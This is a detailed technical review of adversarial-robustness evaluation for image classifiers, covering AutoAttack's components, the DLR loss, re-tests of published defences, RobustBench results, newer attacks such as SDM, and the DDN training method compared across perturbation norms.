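The gradient-free evidence is weaker than it appears. AutoAttack's last component, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and needs only the classifier's outputs. The last column, which Zou and colleagues read as Square Attack's separate result, is probably a running total, because AutoAttack normally runs each later attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and the paper's figures never rise from one column to the next. If so, Square Attack lowered accuracy by only about two more percentage points on each of the two networks without adversarial training, and its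 strength by itself is unknown.

The evidence of robustness is stronger for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. It kept 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training, and it also led under ℓ∞ PGD. But transferred examples reduced its accuracy to 22.56% at an ℓ2 budget where direct PGD reduced it only to 48.63%, so its gradients are also unreliable guides for the attack. It also trained for twenty times as long, which may account for part of the gain. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, it led by only 8.94% to 8.08% in the last AutoAttack column, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower.

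Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try an attack designed for these networks. Taking the worst result for each image across the direct and transferred attacks would be a first step that needs little compute.

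## AutoAttack and the re-test of 49 published models

By 2020 researchers had broken so many published defences that a reader could hardly judge a new robustness claim without an independent test. Carlini and colleagues had written guidelines for such tests, but Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow them could overstate their results. They blamed the need to tune an attack by hand for every new defence. To avoid this tuning, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them use Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size.

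### A step size that adjusts itself

With an ℓ∞ budget, each step k of APGD makes two updates:

zₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + ηₖ · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α) · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), with α = 0.75

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size ηₖ. The second line moves the image three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of the previous move. The influence of a move therefore shrinks by a factor of four with each further step, whereas MI-FGSM at μ = 1 gives every past gradient equal weight.

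APGD's first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and one pixel's gradient is positive, then negative, then positive. Plain PGD with steps of 16 levels would put the pixel at 8, −8 and then 8 levels from its original value. APGD makes the same first move, but momentum and the three-quarter step then put the pixel at −2 and 3, so APGD also tests points between the edges of the budget.

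APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. The next stretch lasts 19%, and each later stretch is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
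- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

In the first stretch of 22 steps, the loss therefore has to rise at least 17 times for the step size to stay the same. The other condition catches searches that cycle without making progress. For example, a search can pass the 75% test by repeatedly raising the loss a little on three steps and losing all of that gain on the fourth.

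After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to continue from there. If every checkpoint halves the step, it falls from 16 levels to one level by step 70 and to an eighth of a level by step 93. The user chooses only the number of steps, and the checkpoints scale with it.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with fixed-step PGD with the same momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. In every case, PGD's loss levelled off below the loss that APGD reached, so a flat loss curve does not mean that an attack has found the maximum.

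### Why the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes

The other weakness that Croce and Hein identified in PGD is its usual loss. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇CE(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over i ≠ y

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the tiny weights that a very confident classifier gives these terms should not hurt it by themselves, but rounding can. Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which rounds a number about two billionths below 1 to exactly 1. If the true class's logit leads by 20, p_y rounds to 1 and the term with ∇z_y disappears. If the lead is above about 100, the other probabilities also round to 0. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack never moves.

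A network can therefore look robust merely because of the scale of its logits. Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradients were almost all zero, is an example. It classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under APGD with a loss that does not depend on scale.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

That loss is a form of the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which HO-FMN also uses:

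DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose that a network multiplies every logit by a positive constant a and adds a constant b. The difference between any two logits becomes

(a·zᵢ + b) − (a·zⱼ + b) = a · (zᵢ − zⱼ)

so b disappears, and a appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The order of the classes stays the same, so the ratio has the same value at every image and therefore the same gradient. Cross-entropy and the plain logit difference survive the shift but not the rescaling, as the following logits show when the first class is the true one:

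| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 105, 103, 101 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive only when it errs. The denominator also affects where the search goes. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, while logits of 5, 3 and −1 give −0.33, although the true class leads by 2 in both cases. The loss therefore favours images on which one wrong class comes close to the true class and the rest fall behind.

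The targeted version, for a target class t, needs a different denominator:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

With the original denominator, the loss for a third-ranked target would be −(z_π1 − z_π3) / (z_π1 − z_π3), which is −1 at every nearby image, so its gradient is zero. Replacing z_π3 in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth logits avoids this.

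### What the step rule and the loss each add

Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD with three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, always with 100 steps and five restarts. They gave PGD three step sizes, with and without momentum. For all three losses, the PGD version that most often gave the lowest accuracy had momentum and a step size of ε/4. The table gives the robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the models:

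| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

The automatic step size lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for APGD, so the loss mattered more than the automatic step size.

However, the effect is very uneven across models. With APGD, nine of the 43 models account for the whole gain from DLR. DLR lowered the accuracy by at least six points on each of these, and by 85 on one. On the other 34 models, cross-entropy was on average slightly stronger. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, APGD left 44.56% accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR. DLR is therefore mainly useful on networks where cross-entropy fails. The logit difference gave much of the same benefit, but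 it was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

Dong and colleagues' white-box tests left open whether momentum helps an attack that can read the gradients. These runs show that it helps a little on networks that resist attack. With cross-entropy and a step of ε/4, momentum lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 44.83% to 44.81% and of their MNIST network from 90.88% to 90.29%. In transfer attacks, by contrast, momentum often doubled the success rate.

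With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models. It did so on 37 with the logit difference and 35 with DLR. It mostly lost where PGD did best with a step size of 2ε. One CIFAR-10 model kept 67.77% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 61.03% under PGD with that step size. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so badly that jumping between the edges of the perturbation budget, a kind of informed random search, works better than gradual ascent.

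### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack combines these four attacks:

| Attack | Amount of search per image | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | Raises the loss inside the budget |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | Moves the image towards one wrong class at a time |
| Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes | Looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error |
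| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | Tries random square patches and uses no gradients |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image; on CIFAR-10, that is every wrong class. The two APGD runs together use up to 1,000 gradients per image.

Targets are used partly because the untargeted version of FAB needs a separate gradient for each class at every step, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Targets also made APGD stronger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, and for one model the accuracy was 35.93% instead of 48.41%. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because the targeted version takes 900 steps over nine targets and the untargeted version takes 500 over five restarts. On most of the MNIST models, the untargeted version did slightly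 better.

### Reported and measured accuracy

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. They got most of the networks from public releases or from the networks' creators, and retrained the rest with the published code. They used the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

Measured accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The median drop was 3.9 points. Some papers had reported accuracy on only part of the test set, so a difference of a point or so may reflect the choice of images as well as the strength of the attack.

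No single attack would have been enough. The table counts the models on which each attack alone beat the reported figure. It also gives the largest number of points by which the attack fell short of the best attack on the same model:

| Attack | Beat the reported figure | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 |
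| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 |

Square Attack has the lowest count, but it beat the reported figure on all nine MNIST models and was usually the strongest attack there.

Individual CIFAR-10 models show how the four attacks cover for each other. The figures are accuracy in percent, under a budget of 8/255 or, for the last model, 0.031:

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
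|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
| Qin and colleagues | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Pang and colleagues proposed a replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss in training. Their model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, far above the 31.4% they reported, and five restarts lowered the figure only to 85.58%. But APGD with the targeted DLR loss fooled the network on every image, so the reported 31.4% was the result of a weak attack. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, also did far better than the white-box attack with cross-entropy, a sign of gradient masking. When Pang and colleagues combined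 their loss with adversarial training, the network kept 43.48%, close to the 44.04% that AutoAttack measured for Mądry and colleagues' network.

The model by Qin and colleagues is the only one whose reported robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, a difference of three images out of 10,000. The original paper had already used a strong attack, a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradients per image. AutoAttack nearly matched that result with far less computation and no tuning. The robust accuracy of Rony and colleagues' network trained with DDN also fell only slightly, from 67.6% to 66.44% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

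Xiao and colleagues' network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its output change abruptly as the image changes. FAB fooled it on no additional images, and both APGD attacks left its accuracy at 32% or higher. Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half of what AutoAttack had measured. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

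The re-test also changed which defences looked best. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with plain adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 47.04%. Seven other models tested at the same budget had higher reported accuracies but scored below that network under AutoAttack. The model with the highest reported accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%, so anyone who chose a method to build on from the published numbers would have started from one weaker than plain adversarial training. The best defences in the re-test were variations on adversarial training, several of them with additional training data.

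### Randomised defences

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for classifiers whose output varies from run to run. They averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, as in expectation over transformation, and used the untargeted losses. Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB for most of these models because its examples lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a little randomness can make them fail. They classified each adversarial image five times and averaged the results.

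The table gives the results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, trains a classifier that is also a generative model. The number after "JEM" is the amount of random refinement the image gets before classification.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of noisy ResNets (Wang and colleagues) | 51.48 | 45.56 |
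| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8 | 26.3 |
| ME-Net alone | 40.8 | 18.2 |
| JEM-10 | 47.6 | 9.92 |
| JEM-1 | 41.8 | 8.15 |
| JEM-0 | 19.8 | 6.36 |

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than reported in all nine cases, including three more tests of JEM at 4/255. The gap was more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. Croce and Hein estimated the reported figures for JEM from published results at other budgets.

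They attacked JEM-0 directly and reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. An attack tailored to either of those models might lower that model's accuracy further.

Cross-entropy was the better of the two APGD losses on every randomised defence, but DLR was better on networks with masked gradients. Maximising DLR pushes an image across the decision boundary, whereas maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the true class. The lower confidence helps against randomised defences because an image that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next run.

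### RobustBench and the cases that AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack became the standard test behind RobustBench, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it in that role. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks models by the second. It also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

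In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained it with 300 million synthetic images. Its accuracy was 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack, the latter about 30 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network. The second-place model, MeanSparse, is the same WideResNet with an added operator that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel, who compares models by their AutoAttack scores, names it the most robust. But APGD with BPDA, a method that replaces a troublesome step on the backward pass, lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the operator.

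Two other entries on RobustBench follow the same pattern, in which someone adds a component to an adversarially trained network:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

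In all three cases AutoAttack measured an improvement, but a better attack lowered the modified network's accuracy below the original's. For the neural ODE block, which replaces part of the network with a differential equation, the better attack added adversarial images made with APGD on the original network. This takes little computation and doesn't require knowing how the new component works. The largest relative error was on Xiao and colleagues' network, where 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD lowered the accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

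Other attacks improve on AutoAttack much less when the defence is an ordinary adversarially trained network. For eleven such entries, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points below the AutoAttack result. These lower figures come from the original papers, which combined AutoAttack with a further multi-target attack. AutoAttack is therefore most likely to greatly overestimate robustness when the defence contains something other than a normally trained network.

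Testing without AutoAttack still produces errors as large as those of 2020. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tests a fast training method that uses one-step adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network trained on plain FGSM examples at the same budget had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

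Researchers with less computing power often run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attacks from 100 steps to 40, which gave accuracies about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. A reduced test does little harm when every model in a comparison gets the same one, but its figures should not be compared with the leaderboard's. How much it misses also depends on the model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the full AutoAttack found nothing on its networks that the two APGD attacks had missed, and describes this as consistent with an absence of gradient masking. But on Xiao and colleagues' network, running only the two APGD attacks could have overstated the accuracy by up to 14 points.

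### Attacks that claim lower figures

Newer attacks mostly change the loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed the probability margin, the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the true class's probability. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

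The first term lowers the true class's probability, and the second raises that of the strongest wrong class. The weight on the second term grows as that wrong class becomes more probable. Xie and colleagues report that their attack outperformed existing single attacks on 29 of the top-ranked models from RobustBench.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from the same margin. They looked at images on which PGD raised cross-entropy more than another attack did but still failed to fool the network. In one example, PGD lowered the true class's probability to 30%, but the classifier was still right because the strongest wrong class had only 20%. The other attack left the true class at 35% but raised a wrong class to 57%, so it succeeded despite its lower cross-entropy (1.057 compared with 1.196). About 1.5% to 3% of images were like this, depending on the network.

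Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), splits the search into stages. The first stage only lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage n uses a ratio which, while the classifier is still right, is essentially

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p₍ₙ₎)

where p₍ₙ₎ is the n-th highest probability. Raising this ratio narrows the true class's lead and also pushes down the n-th class, which frees probability for the strongest wrong class. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages with ten steps each. The steps are plain sign steps of fixed size, with no momentum, so any gain over APGD comes from the losses and their order.

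Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network misclassified at 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training, and the last row is AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD.

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD alone | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 |
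| SDM alone | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 |
| AutoAttack | 58.70 | 55.10 | 53.24 | 51.39 |
| AutoAttack with SDM | 59.02 | 55.35 | 53.78 | 51.80 |

SDM beats APGD alone by four to five points on average, but this is weak evidence that it beats AutoAttack. The APGD results are close to those of PGD, so APGD probably used cross-entropy, and AutoAttack's targeted attacks already close the gap. Over these four networks and four more trained on CIFAR-100, SDM alone was 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack on average. Only the combined version was stronger, by 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network that scores 45% under AutoAttack would score about 44.6% under the combined version.

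The saving in computation is the more useful result. Liu and colleagues report that SDM needs 15% to 20% of the computation AutoAttack does. The saving was larger on an ImageNet transformer, where SDM took 3.12 hours on one graphics card and AutoAttack took 111.92 hours. The network misclassified 70.31% of images under SDM and 70.52% under AutoAttack.

SDM gives up some of AutoAttack's protection, though, because SDM and the probability margin both use probabilities, which change when a network multiplies its logits by a constant. On a network as confident as the one by Atzmon and colleagues, their gradients would vanish as cross-entropy's do. Liu and colleagues tested SDM almost entirely on adversarially trained networks, which rarely have this problem. They also chose the number of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and warn that a new architecture or dataset may need different values.

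### What the path of an attack reveals

A researcher can also record what happens at every step of an attack and look there for signs of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether this works on small convolutional networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and three random starts, and measured their accuracy:

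| Network | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained at 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Trained at 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule then recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients and the step at which the classifier first misclassified the image, for 3,000 images per network. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 60 points apart. Durgule concludes that loss curves cannot separate weak networks from robust ones, and that the step of the first error separates them much better.

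The comparison does not support that conclusion well, because it mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks are about equally robust (72.98% and 75.26% accuracy), so similar curves are to be expected. The step of the first error also can't differ much between the networks at 0.1, because most of the images they classify correctly survive the attack, about 85% for the first network and 89% for the second. A fair test would record the curves at 0.2, where only one of the networks is robust.

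At the first step, the average cosine similarity of the gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which was at least as robust at both budgets. Zou and colleagues had found low similarity in a network trained by reinforcement learning, where it came with hidden adversarial examples. Low similarity can therefore accompany either real robustness or a failed search, and a researcher cannot tell which from the similarity alone.

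Durgule also takes the loss levelling off within 20 steps as a sign that the attack had nearly converged. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss under fixed-step PGD levelled off too, but APGD still found a higher loss. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the 68.24% could be lower under a stronger attack.

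## A classifier trained with the decoupled attack, and how its reported robustness held up

Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with DDN, and AutoAttack lowered its reported accuracy by only about a point. Their paper reported that this network and a similar one for MNIST were more robust than those of Mądry and colleagues. The size of that lead depends heavily on the attack, and the comparison used networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained for a different norm.

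### Training on the nearest error

Mądry and colleagues' min-max training uses the point inside the budget where the loss is highest. Rony and colleagues replace that point with the closest error that DDN finds:

minimise over θ the average of L(θ, x + Π(δ_DDN), y)

Here δ_DDN is the smallest perturbation found in a 100-step run that fools the current classifier, and Π shortens it to length ε if it is longer. The cap ε was 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

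Suppose the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 image lies at distance 0.3. Rony and colleagues' method stops there, where the true class and one wrong class are almost tied, so if the other classes have negligible probability, the cross-entropy is about log 2, or 0.69. A worst-loss attack would continue to distance 1, where the classifier might give the true class a probability of only 1%, a loss of 4.6. If the nearest error lies at distance 1.7, Rony and colleagues' method shortens the perturbation to length 1, and the classifier trains on an image that it still classifies correctly. They intend each training step to push the decision boundary a little further from the image.

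Worst-loss training has a better theoretical basis. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Rony and colleagues concede that their method has no such guarantee, but reply that worst-loss training also relies on approximations in practice, because PGD only estimates the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues themselves note that neural networks do not meet the theorem's exact conditions.

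Running DDN at every training step takes a lot of computation, so on CIFAR-10 Rony and colleagues first trained a Wide ResNet on unaltered images for 200 passes through the data and then used DDN for 30 more. Those 30 passes still needed about 3,000 attack gradients per training image. The network classified 89.0% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 99.01% and 98.53%.

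### How the choice of attack changed the ranking

Rony and colleagues ran three untargeted attacks on each network. They also combined the attacks by keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. These are the accuracies, in percent, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | DDN, 1,000 steps | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
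| MNIST, undefended | 81.8 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 40.8 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 93.1 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 67.3 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 92.7 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 38.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 64.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.6 |

Under DeepFool, the two defended MNIST networks look about equally robust, with Mądry and colleagues' network ahead by 0.4 points. Under the combined attacks, the DDN-trained network leads by 20 points, so a researcher who used only DeepFool would have picked the less robust network. Mądry and colleagues' network also has the larger median perturbation under DeepFool, 5.29 against 4.18, but the smaller one under the combined attacks, 1.83 against 2.55.

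On CIFAR-10, DeepFool ranked the defended networks correctly but showed a lead of 5.2 points instead of 11.5. Its largest error was on the undefended network.

These errors come partly from DeepFool's early stopping. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein build their attack FAB on the same linear approximation, but FAB also biases each step towards the original image, moves back towards that image whenever it finds a misclassified point, and restarts from random points. When they added these features one at a time on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, each made the attack stronger. Across 30 ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was on average 21 points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack, and 91 points higher in the worst case.

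The DDN-trained networks might also have learned to resist DDN in particular, since Rony and colleagues used it for both training and testing. The Carlini–Wagner results count against this, because both networks had almost the same accuracy under that attack as under DDN.

### Re-tests of the DDN-trained networks

Croce and Hein measured 66.44% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack. Its three white-box attacks gave 66.44%, 66.59% and 66.74% when run separately. These attacks use different losses and search methods, so such close agreement would be unlikely if the network had masked its gradients.

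Pintor and colleagues lowered the classifier's robust accuracy to 65.5% with FMN, on 1,000 test images. They describe this as a drop from 67.9%, but that figure comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, and the combined attacks had already reached 67.6%. Their result is less than a point below AutoAttack's 66.44%, and a random sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. FMN may have found errors that AutoAttack missed, but the gap could also come from testing on different images.

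In Pintor and colleagues' tests, FMN, DDN, the Brendel–Bethge attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack all reached a median of 0.91 on this network with settings tuned for each image. Rony and colleagues' combined median was 0.82. A stronger set of attacks should give a smaller median on the same images, so the two groups' images or test conditions must have differed.

For the DDN-trained MNIST network, Pintor and colleagues measured a median of 2.50 with FMN, close to the 2.55 of the original three-attack test. They also report that FMN's robust accuracies agreed with existing evaluations on the networks other than the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network. The reported robust accuracy of 87.2% at a budget of 1.5 therefore appears roughly right.

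### The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under stronger attacks

The 67.3% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was much too high. FMN's median perturbation on that network was below 1.5 even with a single setting for the whole dataset, so perturbations within 1.5 reduced accuracy on that sample to below 50%.

Evidence of the weakness had appeared before the DDN paper. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the public network with a wide range of methods and reduced its accuracy to 35% at the same budget. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* then lowered it to 25.8% with an attack by Francesco Croce, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Hein:

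| Attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 | Tested by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Rony and colleagues | 93.1 |
| PGD, one start | Croce, Rauber and Hein | 88.6 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | Croce, Rauber and Hein | 74.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Rony and colleagues | 73.0 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | Rony and colleagues | 69.9 |
| Best of DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN | Rony and colleagues | 67.3 |
| Boundary attack | Schott and colleagues | 37 |
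| All attacks combined | Schott and colleagues | 35 |
| Linear-region attack | Croce, Rauber and Hein | 25.8 |

The papers used different samples, but the difference is too small to matter. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used 500 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points, and their DeepFool result of 93.2% almost matches Rony and colleagues' 93.1%.

The linear-region attack relies on the structure of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of a huge number of regions of the input space. Within one region, finding the closest error is a convex problem, which a standard solver can handle. The attack works in four steps:

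1. It takes a training image of another class and searches along the line towards the original image for the decision boundary.
2. It picks a random point near the closest error so far.
3. It solves for the closest error in that point's region and keeps the result if it is an improvement.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for up to 500 regions from each of five starting images.

The attack's main drawback is its running time. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with three starting images each, it took 150 hours on one graphics card. A Carlini–Wagner attack with up to 100,000 steps per search took 55 hours, and DeepFool took less than a minute.

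Most of the attacks that did well on this MNIST network can start far from the original image. The boundary attack and the linear-region attack both start from a misclassified image, and Pintor and colleagues ran FMN from such an image as well as from the original. DDN always starts from the original, where Pintor and colleagues suspect the loss is flat or noisy, which would leave DDN without a good direction for its first steps. Even with the best of ten settings for each image, DDN's median perturbation was nearly 40% larger than FMN's.

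The boundary attack uses no gradients, yet it did far better than the gradient-based attacks, a classic sign of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues had tested their network in ℓ2 only with PGD, and reported good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues point out that this result implied a median perturbation above 5, whereas the boundary attack found a median of 1.4.

The stronger attacks also weaken the case that Mądry and colleagues' network is more robust in ℓ2 than an undefended one, and they imply that any protection it gives is small. In Rony and colleagues' tests, it was 26 points ahead of their undefended network at a budget of 1.5. Under FMN, its median was 1.23, compared with 1.41 for an undefended network with a different architecture. Croce, Rauber and Hein compared it with the undefended network that Mądry's group had released alongside it, and found 25.8% accuracy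 compared with 7.8%.

Even with these results, the DDN-trained MNIST network was more robust in ℓ2 than the network Rony and colleagues compared it with, and by much more than the reported 20 points.

### Training for one norm and testing in another

Rony and colleagues write that their models outperform the Madry defence. They took the rival networks from the GitHub account of Mądry's group but don't name the file they used. Pintor and colleagues identify the group's public challenge networks as trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The MNIST network's accuracy on unaltered images, 98.53%, also exactly matches Croce and Hein's measurement of the group's ℓ∞ network. The ℓ2 test therefore almost certainly compared Rony and colleagues' networks, trained for ℓ2, with networks trained for ℓ∞.

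On MNIST, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.5 must change at least 25 pixels to stay within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, since 25 changes of 0.3 have a length of 1.5. If the attacker spreads the same length evenly over nine pixels, each changes by 0.5, a larger perturbation than the network was trained on. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.5 must change at least 254 of the 3,072 values to stay within 8/255.

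Pintor and colleagues' medians show how the ranking changes with the norm. Each figure is the smallest median that any of their attacks reached, with settings tuned for each image:

| Norm | MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, trained with DDN | CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, trained with DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 13 |
| ℓ1 | 2.95 | 12.04 | 3.04 | 8.26 |
| ℓ2 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
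| ℓ∞ | 0.330 | 0.226 | 0.032 | 0.024 |

The DDN-trained networks are more robust in three of the four norms, and Mądry and colleagues' networks are more robust in ℓ∞, the norm used to train them. The ℓ2 test is therefore evidence about which network to use against ℓ2 attacks, but it cannot show that training on the nearest error works better than training on the worst loss, because the two networks were also trained with different norms.

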